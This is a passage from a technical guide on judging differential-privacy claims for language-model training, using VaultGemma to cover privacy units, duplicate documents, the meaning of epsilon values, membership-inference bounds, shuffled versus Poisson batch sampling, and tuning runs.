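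This formula holds for every differentially private procedure, but it is loose for DP-SGD. Under random sampling, most batches contain none of the k copies, a few contain one, and hardly any contain all of them. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) calculates the privacy loss directly from these probabilities. Ganesh tried this method on a run with 2,000 steps, a 1% sampling probability and σ = 1. For a group of nine, it gave an ε close to nine times that of a single example. A standard program that relied on the generic formula returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, partly because of numerical problems.

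For a document with seven copies in VaultGemma's training data, the generic formula makes δ almost 190,000 times larger, while a direct calculation could keep it at its original value. At that δ, ε would still be at least 14, because Ganesh treats k times the single-example ε as a lower limit. The guarantee is weak on either calculation, but only tests of the model's output can show whether it has memorized such documents. A weak guarantee is not evidence that it has.

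### Why k can be larger than seven

The sampling step can draw one document at most seven times, but a long document takes up several sequences each time. A 5,000-word report has around 6,700 tokens, so it spans seven or eight sequences per draw, or about 50 after seven draws. The number of sequences that contain a secret depends on how much of the report mentions it. A phone number on one line is in one sequence per draw, or two if a boundary splits it, while a diagnosis discussed throughout the report is in all 50 or so.

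Copies on other websites add to the total. News stories, forum threads and contact details often reappear elsewhere with small changes, and each version is a new document that the team may draw several times. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, where they wanted to keep the news articles and posts from the programming site Stack Overflow used in their experiment out of their model's pretraining data, which came from a public web crawl. Filtering by web address was not enough, so they also used a program that finds approximate duplicates. The VaultGemma team describes several filters for its data but gives no upper limit on copies from different sources.

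Whether copies matter depends on the unit. Chua and colleagues made a separate record for each recipient of an email, so a message to fifty people became fifty records with the same text. All fifty belong to one unit if the unit is the sender, but k is 50 if the unit is the record. Deduplication would help here, but it misses reworded versions, such as two journalists' different emails about the same source.

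### What user-level protection costs

A developer that knows which user each example came from can protect whole users in two ways. It can keep at most k examples per user and run ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to protect a group of k examples. Or it can sample users instead of examples, average the gradients from each sampled user's text, and clip that average. One user then changes the sum of these clipped averages by at most the clipping limit C, however much they wrote.

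Both ways make learning harder. Ganesh and Charles report in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (2025) that user-level training needs significantly more noise than example-level training, and that the problem gets worse as models grow. Using a larger unit also leaves fewer units in the dataset. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that private fine-tuning typically needs at least tens of thousands of units, which a technology company can easily reach if each unit is a user but would be very hard to reach if each unit is a hospital.

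Chua and colleagues measured the loss of quality with a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They fine-tuned it on the Enron emails, with the sender as the unit, and on book summaries, with the book as the unit. The table shows perplexity for the method that samples whole users or books. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| ε | Enron emails, by sender | Book summaries, by book |
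|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.08 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.36 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 30.98 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.32 | 27.02 |
| No privacy | 18.64 | 24.12 |

On the emails, even the weak guarantee of ε = 8 raised perplexity by almost ten points. Capping the number of emails per sender hurts the model partly because it discards data. Without any noise, keeping two emails per sender instead of ten raised perplexity from 19.53 to 23.00.

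The table compares private training with non-private training, and Chua and colleagues did not train an example-level model at the same ε. Their results still allow a rough estimate of how much perplexity rises when the guarantee covers a whole sender instead of one record. In one run they kept ten records per sender and reached a perplexity of 28.51 at a sender-level ε of 8. By Ganesh's lower limit, the ε for a single record in that run is at most 0.8. So at an ε of about 1, the model could reach 28.5 or lower if the guarantee covered one record, but only about 33.4 if it covered a whole sender, a difference of around five points.

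Charles and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with a 350-million-parameter model and about 136 million examples from 342,477 Stack Overflow users. The median user had about 128 examples, so an example-level guarantee would have guaranteed most of them little privacy. Fine-tuning with user-level DP gave better predictions than no fine-tuning in every setting they tried, and on Stack Overflow, sampling users always did at least as well as capping examples. They also ran tests on news articles, treating each website as a user. There were only 8,759 websites, so they calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many, which makes the ε values for those tests hypothetical. The researchers in both studies shuffled their data instead of sampling it at random, as the proof requires, so their ε values are useful for comparing methods but are not real guarantees.

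User-level fine-tuning therefore seems practical for a company with hundreds of thousands of users and a fairly small model. Neither study tested user-level pretraining or a model close in size to the leading chat systems.

### What a complete claim must state

A developer that reports an ε should also name the unit the guarantee protects. If the unit is a user, the developer should explain how accounts correspond to people, who counts as the owner of a message with several participants, and how many examples each user could contribute.

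A privacy guarantee should also include its adjacency rule, because an ε of 2 for adding or removing a unit can correspond to an ε as high as 4 for replacing one. An unclear rule can also lead to errors in the code.

For duplicates, the developer should state whether copies count as one unit or several, how often training may include the same document, and how near-copies were handled. The developer should also list any data that influenced the model but that the guarantee doesn't cover. For a privately fine-tuned model, this usually includes all the pretraining text. For VaultGemma, it includes whatever text Google used to build the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), which the team describes as non-private.

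The VaultGemma team does disclose most of this, in different parts of its technical report. Put together, its claim would read roughly as follows:

Blanking out any one 1,024-token training sequence changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e² plus an additive 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Identical sequences count as separate sequences. The training data may include the same document up to seven times, with no stated limit on copies from other sources. The guarantee does not cover the data used to build the tokenizer.

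## Judge the epsilon

How much a factor of e² matters depends on what an observer already believed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular letter was in a model's training data, and then examines the model. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

> odds after = odds before × P(model | letter in the data) / P(model | letter not in the data)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1/9. Leaving δ aside, differential privacy ensures that seeing the output multiplies those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 2 the odds can rise to 7.39/9, or 0.82, which is a probability of 45%. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines works through the same example at ε = 7, where a 10% suspicion can become near-certainty.

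| ε | e^ε | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 15% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 86% | 98% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, for an observer who knows all the other training data and has unlimited computing power.

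The table covers only whether the letter was in the data. An observer who already knows it was may want to know which of two diagnoses it mentions. Unless the adjacency rule covers replacement, the observer's odds on a diagnosis can grow by a factor of up to e^(2ε), so at ε = 2 a 10% suspicion could rise to 86%.

The bound is much more useful for secrets that are hard to guess. A guess at a random four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If the PIN appears in only one privacy unit, a model with ε = 2 can raise that chance to at most about 7 in 10,000, and one with ε = 8 to about 30%. For a random ten-digit account number, even ε = 8 keeps the chance of a correct guess below one in a million, plus δ. A large ε can therefore protect an account number while giving almost no protection to a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has HIV.

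### The values in use

The table lists VaultGemma with the other language products for which Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* or Khavkin and Toch's *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (2025) gives some information. The first three rows are language models, and the rest are systems that collect words or help users select text.

| Product | ε | Privacy unit |
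|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 2.0 | One 1,024-token sequence |
| Gboard next-word prediction | 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language | One device over 24 hours |
| Microsoft Office suggested replies | 4 | One user over six months |
| Gboard discovery of new words | 0.32 | One word |
| Apple QuickType discovery of new words | 16 | One user over one day |
| Android text selection | "in the hundreds" | Not stated |

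Gboard's ε of 0.32 is the smallest in the table but not the strongest guarantee, because it covers a single word and a user can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days. By simple addition, the bound for all 60 is about 19. Apple's ε also needs context, because Apple uses local DP, which usually requires a larger ε to give useful results. In local DP, each phone adds noise before sending anything, so Apple never receives the exact data. Khavkin and Toch list QuickType at ε = 8 because they count one report from a phone, while Desfontaines counts a whole day, in which a phone may send two.

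Values outside language processing vary even more. Wikipedia's statistics on page views have an ε of 0.72 per user per day. A LinkedIn service for advertisers allows 34.9 per user, per month and per analyst. Desfontaines warns against ranking organizations by such figures. A system with ε = 0.2 per user per day protects a single day better than one with ε = 3 per user per month, but adding its daily values gives a bound of 6 for a 30-day month.

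Khavkin and Toch found a median ε of 2.7 in commercial deployments, 5.8 in government and nonprofit ones, and 0.1 in academic papers. They converted values to a daily rate where they could. The academic median is of little use for judging language models because many of the papers concern simple statistics such as counts. Research on privately trained language models commonly uses ε values between 1 and 16.

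Anyone who wants to compare a developer's ε with those of similar products has to search for the values. In 2019, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public registry to make this easier. OpenDP, an open-source project based at Harvard, now has one online, and its *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* reports that the prototype held 21 real deployments. The registry sorts entries into tiers by how much detail they disclose, not by how good the deployments are.

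NIST plans a registry of its own. Howarth, Altman and colleagues published the draft proposal, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, in September 2025, and comments closed that December. In conference slides, Howarth gave August 2026 as the approximate launch date. It is unclear whether the registry has opened, because NIST's page for the proposal lists only the 2025 draft.

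### What a small ε costs

Developers accept large epsilons mainly because the noise needed for smaller ones makes models less accurate. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from a 2022 study by De and colleagues, who trained networks to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes.

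| ε | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, after pretraining on other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 96.7% |

Pretraining without DP removes nearly all of the cost, but it leaves the pretraining data unprotected.

*VaultGemma* compares its model with the non-private Gemma 3 1B and GPT-2 on several tests. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage from four options, so random guessing scores 25. The other tests are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions about everyday physics (PIQA), school science (ARC-Easy) and short texts (BoolQ).

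| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| BoolQ | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

VaultGemma scored lower than GPT-2 on HellaSwag, so the team's description of private models as about five years behind is slightly generous for this test. DP probably accounts for only part of the 22-point gap to Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. Comparisons with HellaSwag scores published elsewhere need care too, because the technical report says the prompts contained no worked examples, while Google's model card gives the same score but says they contained ten.

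A developer can estimate this cost before committing to a full training run. The VaultGemma team did so with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small runs to predict the result of a large one. They built on the work of McKenna and colleagues, who had measured how a model's error depends on its size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio. For each combination of size and noise, the team trained seven models at different learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights) and used a fitted curve to find the best rate. They also trained models for five different numbers of steps and fitted the formula

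> L = E + A / T^α

where L is the model's error in predicting text, T is the number of steps, and E, A and α are fitted constants. As T grows, the error approaches E, which is therefore a floor that longer training at the same noise cannot get below. The prediction for the final model was within 1% of the error it actually reached, so a developer can work out roughly what a smaller ε would cost.

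Developers don't always cite accuracy as the reason for their choice of epsilon. Khavkin and Toch found no stated reason for 8 of the 32 commercial deployments in their survey. Microsoft's researchers tested their method for suggested replies at epsilons from 0.5 to 4, with 3 as the main setting. The product uses 4, the most that company policy allows for any user over six months.

### A limit on DP-SGD

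In January 2026 Ertan and van Dijk, in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that too little noise always leaves a large privacy risk. They considered a single pass over the training data, divided into M steps, and an attacker who sees every noisy update. Either the noise multiplier σ is at least

> 1 / √(2 ln M)

or the attacker has a test for membership whose true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by a wide margin. For CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, M is 390. The threshold is then 0.29, and the margin works out at 44 percentage points if the program shuffles the data into batches, or 28 with random sampling.

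They then trained models with exactly the threshold noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after 25 passes fell from 82.2% to 43.4%. The accuracy of a 136-million-parameter language model that sorted news stories by topic fell from 91.4% to 82.6%. Even this much noise gave no useful guarantee, since ε for the CIFAR-10 run was at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25.

DP-SGD can still produce a model that is both private and accurate. De and colleagues reached 81.4% on the same photographs at ε = 8, with a noise multiplier of 9.4, more than thirty times the threshold. They could add that much noise because they used batches of about 16,000 photographs and a different network. Ertan and van Dijk chose most of their settings for training without noise, which probably made the losses worse, and they say that private learning remains feasible. VaultGemma's noise multiplier, 0.614, was also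 well above the threshold, which the formula puts at 0.22 for the roughly 24,500 steps in one pass over its data. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a small ε from a run with very little noise, but it does not limit accuracy for developers who can train with enormous batches.

### Is an ε of 8 worth anything?

Some researchers regard a bound of e^8 as almost no guarantee, and the table of odds supports them. Gomez and colleagues make the same point with De's run at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If an attacker tests whether particular photographs were in the training data and accepts a false positive rate of 10%, those values of ε and δ alone would allow the attacker to recognize 99.95% of the photographs that were.

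But the same run satisfies many other (ε, δ) pairs, and together they form a trade-off curve, which gives the highest possible true positive rate for every false positive rate. Gomez and colleagues calculated this curve and found that the attacker could recognize at most 61% of the training photographs. They also showed that one number, μ, describes the curve almost perfectly. In Gaussian differential privacy, a value of μ means that detecting a record is at least as hard as deciding whether a single random draw came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The limit on the attacker is

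> true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. For De's run μ is 1.57. The last column below applies Bayes' rule to an attacker who began with a 10% suspicion and whose test then came out positive.

| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate | Suspicion after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 40% |
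| 1% | 22% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 6.4% | 88% |
| 0.01% | 1.6% | 95% |

An attacker can still become confident about a few records, but not most. To go from 10% to 99.7% confidence that a record was in the training data, the attacker needs a result that is e^8 times as likely with the record as without it. Under the Gaussian approximation, only about eight training runs in a million would produce one.

The same curve limits an attacker's chance of guessing a secret, if we replace the false positive rate with the chance of guessing correctly without the model. For the four-digit PIN, the highest success rate falls from about 30% to 1.6%. So the critics are right to fault a developer that publishes only ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, because readers then have to assume the weakest guarantee those values allow. But they are too harsh on the training run itself, because its actual guarantee is much stronger.

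Desfontaines defends large values on practical grounds. His example is a model of hospital stays that is useful only at ε = 42. Better accounting might lower this to 21, and closer analysis might show that the bound for a single visit is 7 and that three quarters of patients visited only once. If the value still seems too high, he asks what the hospital would do instead. Usually it would use an informal method such as k-anonymity, which removes details until each person looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Researchers keep breaking such methods, and raising k often does not fix them, whereas lowering ε far enough always restores a meaningful guarantee. He quotes John Abowd, former chief scientist of the US Census Bureau, who described the first step as going "from infinite to bounded privacy loss".

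This is a good argument for using DP, but it does not show that a given ε is small enough. An ε of 300 is also finite, but it rules out practically nothing. The alternative to DP is also different for language models, because developers who don't use it will usually train normally and rely on filters. That gives a more capable model, so developers need to know how much protection DP would provide in return for the lost accuracy.

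Desfontaines also points out that practical attacks do surprisingly badly against DP models, even at large ε. He admits that the data are limited and that researchers don't fully understand why. This may be partly because real attackers know much less than the proof assumes and many secrets are hard to guess. Still, failed attacks are weak evidence of privacy, and some models with an ε of 8 reveal a great deal.

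### Equal ε, unequal leakage

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned many language models with the same ε and δ and found that some leaked far more than others. They varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and added enough noise each time to reach the target ε.

The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 on about 33,000 Enron emails and checked whether the models leaked details such as phone numbers. They also trained two sizes of Llama 2 on TOFU, a collection of profiles of invented authors, and asked the models which genre each author wrote in. They used ε values from 1 to 16 and tried 60 combinations of settings for each Llama experiment. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting text, because a model that has learned nothing can't leak anything.

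The largest differences appeared in a version of TOFU that the researchers had expanded to four times its size with paraphrases. At ε = 8, some of the 7-billion-parameter Llama models named the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others did so for very few. The differences grew with model size, dataset size and ε.

For the emails, the researchers measured leakage by finding the shortest prompt that made a model produce a secret, then dividing the secret's length by the prompt's length. Leakage increased most strongly with the learning rate (regression coefficient 0.51), followed by the number of steps (0.37) and the batch size (0.13). For the same total computation, large batches and few steps leaked less than small batches and many steps. Developers who tune these settings for accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose models that leak more.

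The learning rate matters so much partly because, by the post-processing rule, it does not enter the privacy calculation. The accountant gives the same ε for a high learning rate as for one close to zero, which leaves the model almost unchanged.

None of this contradicts the guarantee, which is only an upper bound. The secrets also probably appeared in several records each. With four paraphrases of a profile, an ε of 8 per record becomes a bound of 32 for all four, which is too weak to prevent a model from learning an author's genre. A phone number in an email signature may appear in hundreds of messages. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against DP for a secret that occurs once. It is strong evidence against comparing models by ε alone, since a model with ε = 4 may well leak more than one with ε = 8.

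Hu and colleagues conclude that regulators would have to test each model, or set a limit on ε strict enough for the proof alone to give adequate protection. Suppose an agency tests a model with ε = 8, finds little leakage and approves every model with an ε of 8 or less. Another developer could meet that limit with different settings and release a model that leaks much more.

They could not fully explain the differences. The true ε of the finished models may have differed even though the proved ε was the same. They audited the models to check this, but the audited values had almost no correlation with leakage (−0.13), perhaps because the audit was too weak. The models may also have had different trade-off curves. In a simulation, three runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 steps all had ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶, but their curves differed everywhere else.

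### What to report besides ε

A developer could avoid some of these problems by publishing the whole trade-off curve. Gomez and colleagues consider this impractical as a standard and propose reporting μ instead. Software can calculate μ in seconds from the training settings, and a smaller μ always means a stronger guarantee for the same privacy unit and adjacency rule. A smaller ε does not always mean a stronger guarantee when δ differs. With Gaussian noise, for example, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31).

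| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | At 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.4% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 20% | 59% |
| 2 | 10 | 37% | 76% |

Most existing advice about safe values is in terms of ε. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, suggest converting an ε limit to a μ limit by dividing by five, so an organization whose limit was ε = 2 would now require a μ of at most 0.4. They consider dividing by three sufficient where very unlikely events don't matter. The rule converts targets, but it can't determine a model's μ from its published ε and δ. Gomez and colleagues prove that some procedures satisfy a given (ε, δ) pair but have no finite μ.

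VaultGemma shows a practical limit of the proposal. As a rule of thumb, μ describes DP-SGD accurately if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and the run has at least 400 steps. VaultGemma had more than enough steps, but its noise multiplier was only 0.614. Its developers could still calculate a valid μ, but that value might make the guarantee look weaker than it is. Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing a table of the curve in such cases. Neither μ nor the curve would capture the effect of the learning rate.

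To judge an epsilon, readers need the training settings and the results of leakage tests. Both are among the nine kinds of information that privacy experts asked for in *We Need a Standard* (2025), an interview study about a possible label for DP products. The experts also wanted to know the privacy unit, the algorithm, and what the numbers mean.

Official US guidance is similarly broad. In March 2025 NIST published the final version of Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226). NIST says the guidelines should help organizations think more consistently about claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. They arrange the factors to consider in a pyramid. According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, ε and δ are at the top, and below them come the privacy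 unit, the algorithm, its accuracy and bias, the trust model (who sees the raw data), security and data collection. Each level depends on the ones beneath it, so a small ε gives little protection if, for instance, too many employees can read the original records. The guidelines also describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice.

By these standards, VaultGemma's disclosure is good but incomplete. The published settings are nearly enough for an outsider to calculate the full curve, but the team's table omits the exact number of training sequences and the learning rate.

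## Check that the privacy calculation matches the training run

With the full settings of a training run, an outsider can rerun the privacy accountant and confirm the reported ε, but this only checks the arithmetic. The accountant's formula assumes a particular way of choosing batches. If the training program chose them differently, the ε is correct for a different procedure from the one used to train the model.

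The usual formula assumes Poisson sampling, in which every example enters each batch independently. Most training programs instead shuffle the data once per epoch (a full pass through the data) and split them into batches of equal size. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, found that most implementations of DP-SGD also did this, while developers commonly reported ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues did the same when they introduced DP-SGD in 2016, writing that they shuffled for efficiency and assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Shuffling is more efficient because fetching random records from a dataset too large for memory is slow.

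### A dataset of twelve records

In a simplified example, twelve records are split into three batches of four, and each clipped gradient is a single number between −1 and 1. Maria's record contributes +1 and the other eleven contribute −1 each. An observer sees the sum of each batch and wants to know whether Maria's record is present or has been replaced by a blank that contributes 0.

Without the noise, the three sums under shuffling would be −4, −4 and −2 if Maria's record is there, and −4, −4 and −3 if it is blank, in some random order. Every batch has exactly four places, so the batch with Maria's place in it has only three of the −1s. In both cases its sum differs from the other two, so the observer can tell which batch it is.

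Poisson sampling prevents this. A batch may contain two, four or six of the other records by chance, so an unusual sum is only weak evidence about Maria. Even an observer who knows which of the other eleven records entered each batch, and subtracts their contributions, learns nothing about where Maria's record went.

| | Maria's record is there | Maria's record is blank |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, after adding 4 to each sum | One batch at 2, the rest at 0 | One batch at 1, the rest at 0 |
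| Poisson, after subtracting the other records | Typically one batch at 1, the rest at 0 | All batches at 0 |

Both rows differ by 1 in a single batch, but shuffling is worse because of the size of the noise. Chua and colleagues used the same construction with 10,000 batches and a noise multiplier of 0.5. The largest of 10,000 draws of that noise is usually around 1.9. A batch at 1 is therefore hard to pick out from the others, but a batch at 2 is already about level with the largest noise, and a small positive draw of its own noise can put it above every other batch.

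A simple test is whether any batch reads above 3.5. Under the normal distribution, this happens with shuffling in about one run in 740 if Maria's record is there, and in one run in 3.3 million if it is blank. The Poisson accountant gives an ε just under 1.96 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which would allow such a reading in at most one run in 320,000 when her record is there, so the guarantee is false for the shuffled run. With real Poisson sampling, the two rates are about one in 3.3 million and one in 78 million, both below δ, which the guarantee allows.

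Chua and colleagues searched over thresholds like this one for the test that proves the highest ε. These are their results for one epoch:

| Noise multiplier | ε by Poisson accounting | True ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

In the first row, batches in a fixed, publicly known order would have an ε of about 10.997, so shuffling added almost no protection. The error can also be in the other direction, because at large values of ε Poisson sampling needs more noise than shuffling does. But at the small values that developers like to report, the Poisson figure is usually too low.

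In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues extended the lower bounds to several epochs and still found large gaps, even when reshuffling the data every epoch. They also trained models to predict clicks on about 46 million online ads. At the same noise level, shuffling and Poisson sampling produced about equally accurate models. When they gave the shuffled runs the extra noise that the lower bound requires, those models did worse at small ε. Papers that shuffled and reported Poisson values may therefore have made private training look more accurate than it is.

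### Claimed and audited values

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) audited the settings of two published studies. The audits measured how well an attacker can tell runs with a planted record from runs without it. One study, by De and colleagues, trained image classifiers and stated that it shuffled. The other study fine-tuned language models, and the auditors inferred the shuffling from its code. About two thirds of the 101 combinations of settings had a substantial gap. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

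| Dataset | Task | Claimed ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Language | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat | Language | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| QNLI | Language | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| SST-2 | Language | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 | Images | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The gap is largest for the language models, probably because they were trained with little noise. The gap for CIFAR-10 is tiny, so the ε = 8 for De's run, the example in the previous section, is probably close to correct.

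The auditors ran a simplified procedure instead of testing the published models. It kept the same noise, number of steps and number of epochs, but replaced the gradients with numbers like those in the toy dataset. This is enough to refute a guarantee, which has to hold for every dataset, but it is little evidence of what the published models leak.

Their tests on real networks are more reassuring. They trained a small network to tell T-shirts from trousers, with a claimed ε of 1. An attacker who could plant one gradient in every batch reached an audited ε of 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. When the attacker could plant only the target's own gradient, the audited ε never exceeded 1. If a model was trained on shuffled batches but its ε was calculated for Poisson sampling, the reported ε is wrong, but this doesn't show that the model leaks badly.

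A developer who has already trained with shuffling can still make a valid claim. Shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, so the formula for a fixed order gives an upper bound on ε, though it may be high. For the MNLI settings the bound is about 87, so the true ε for the run with a claimed ε of 3 is between 12.7 and 87.

Some data loaders don't shuffle the whole dataset. They mix records only within a small buffer, or form batches first and then shuffle the order of the batches. For a claimed ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 0.09 with full shuffling, 0.29 with a buffer holding a tenth of the data, and 1.00 when only the order of the batches was shuffled.

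### What has changed since 2024

Random allocation, also called balls-and-bins sampling, is now a good substitute for shuffling. It assigns each example to one random batch per epoch, independently of the others. Each example is still used exactly once per epoch, but batch sizes vary a little, and in the toy dataset the other records would no longer give Maria away. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (2024) found that models trained this way were about as accurate as with shuffling, with privacy close to that of Poisson sampling in practical cases, but nobody could yet calculate a tight ε for it. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar report in *Counting on Dummies* (2026) that tight and efficient accounting now exists, and *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) aims to make it faster.

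van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, give a formula simple enough to use by hand. With a noise multiplier of 1 and a single epoch of about 1.14 million steps, no test for membership can have a true positive rate more than one percentage point above its false positive rate. They also give a counterexample that shows why their argument does not carry over to ordinary shuffling.

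So the 2024 findings no longer describe what developers could do, but they still apply to runs that shuffle data into fixed batches. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) still lists tight accounting for those runs as an open problem. Ertan and van Dijk wrote in January 2026 that most implementations continued to shuffle while reporting privacy values calculated for Poisson sampling.

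Random allocation also needs its own accountant. Che and Xu proved that the formulas for Poisson sampling remain valid for random allocation in some older accountants, which track only whole-number moments of the privacy loss. Those formulas are not valid in accountants that use the full distribution of the loss, the kind used to compute VaultGemma's ε. The two sampling schemes are similar enough that the error would often be small, but there is little reason to accept it when a correct calculation is available.

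### How VaultGemma made Poisson sampling practical

The other repair is to train in the way the proof assumes. The VaultGemma team did this by padding or trimming its random batches to a fixed size, a method called truncated Poisson sampling. Chua and colleagues had prepared all the batches in advance with a large parallel computation, but the VaultGemma team drew them during training, at about the speed of an ordinary data pipeline. Padding took up less than 2% of each batch. That fits the published settings, which leave an average of about 6,300 of the 524,288 places (1.2%) empty.

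Dropping examples departs slightly from the proof. If a batch is overfull, removing one record can let another take its place, and the sum then changes by two gradients instead of one. Chua and colleagues deal with this by adding a term to δ:

> extra δ = T · (1 + e^ε) · P(a batch overflows)

T is the number of steps. With VaultGemma's settings, the chance that any one batch overflows is about 10⁻¹⁸, so the extra δ is about 10⁻¹², or 1% of the δ that Google reports. The extra δ would be larger for a developer who left less room in each batch. Feldman and colleagues describe a tighter analysis by Ganesh that counts the double change only when a batch can overflow.

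With Poisson sampling, VaultGemma's zeroing-out rule gives the same ε as adding or removing a sequence, though not the same as replacing one.

Privacy proofs for Poisson sampling also assume that nobody sees the batch sizes. An observer who knew that a toy batch had four records and summed to −2 could work out that Maria's was one of them. This hardly matters for VaultGemma, because outsiders see only the finished weights. But in federated learning, a server can count the messages that arrive from phones. Feldman and colleagues hide the count by adding a random number of dummy messages. In their tests, using dummies raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once their average number equalled the standard deviation of the batch size.

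### Tuning runs

Developers usually try several learning rates, clipping limits and batch sizes, and keep whatever works best. If those trials use the private data, an ε calculated from the final run alone is too low.

Choosing a learning rate can leak information about the training data. Suppose a developer compares two learning rates without adding noise, and the results are nearly tied. One unusual record could then decide which rate is chosen. That choice affects the finished model, and the final run's ε doesn't cover the effect. The leak is probably small in most cases, since a choice among seven learning rates carries less than three bits of information, but differential privacy is meant to replace such estimates with a proven bound.

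If every trial is private, composition bounds the total privacy loss. Twenty trials and a final run, each with ε = 2, have a total ε of at most 42. This bound is very pessimistic when the developer publishes only the winning model. Papernot and Steinke's *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) proves guarantees for this case when every trial is private. It also shows that choosing settings from non-private runs can leak private information. Tuning on public data avoids the problem.

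VaultGemma's technical report does not state which data the team used for its scaling-law runs or whether the ε of 2.0 includes those runs. It lists settings only for the final run.

### Publishing only the final model

The proof for DP-SGD allows for an observer who sees every intermediate model, but most developers publish only the last one. The proven limit on privacy loss still holds in that case, because the final model can't reveal more than the whole sequence does.

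A developer might want to claim a smaller ε because the training checkpoints are hidden. Theorists have proved such reductions for convex problems, where any local minimum of the error is also a global minimum, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Chua and colleagues cite a result by Annamalai that, with Poisson sampling, no general reduction is possible without further assumptions, for instance about the function that measures the model's error. This result concerns the worst case, and a particular model with hidden checkpoints may well leak less. Still, an evaluator should not accept the smaller ε unless the developer can prove that the extra assumptions hold for its network.

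The same proof shows that a developer can publish checkpoints from the final run without raising ε. But it covers only what the program computes from the noisy sums. The guarantee does not cover a chart of the error on private training data, calculated without noise, or checkpoints from tuning runs that the accounting left out.

### Questions for the developer

- **How did the program choose each batch?** The answer should come from the data-loading code, not from the accountant's settings. If the program shuffled into fixed batches, ask for the ε that a fixed order would give.
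- **What was the largest batch allowed, and what did truncation add to δ?** Ask also who could see the batch sizes before padding.
- **Which adjacency rule does the accountant use?** If it is zeroing-out or add-remove, ask for the ε under replacement as well.
- **How many earlier runs used the private data?** Find out whether they were private, how the developer chose among them, and whether the reported ε includes them.
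- **What has the developer released besides the final weights?** This includes checkpoints, training logs and error curves. If the reported ε depends on keeping intermediate models secret, ask for the theorem and for evidence that its assumptions hold.

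## Look for errors in the privacy code

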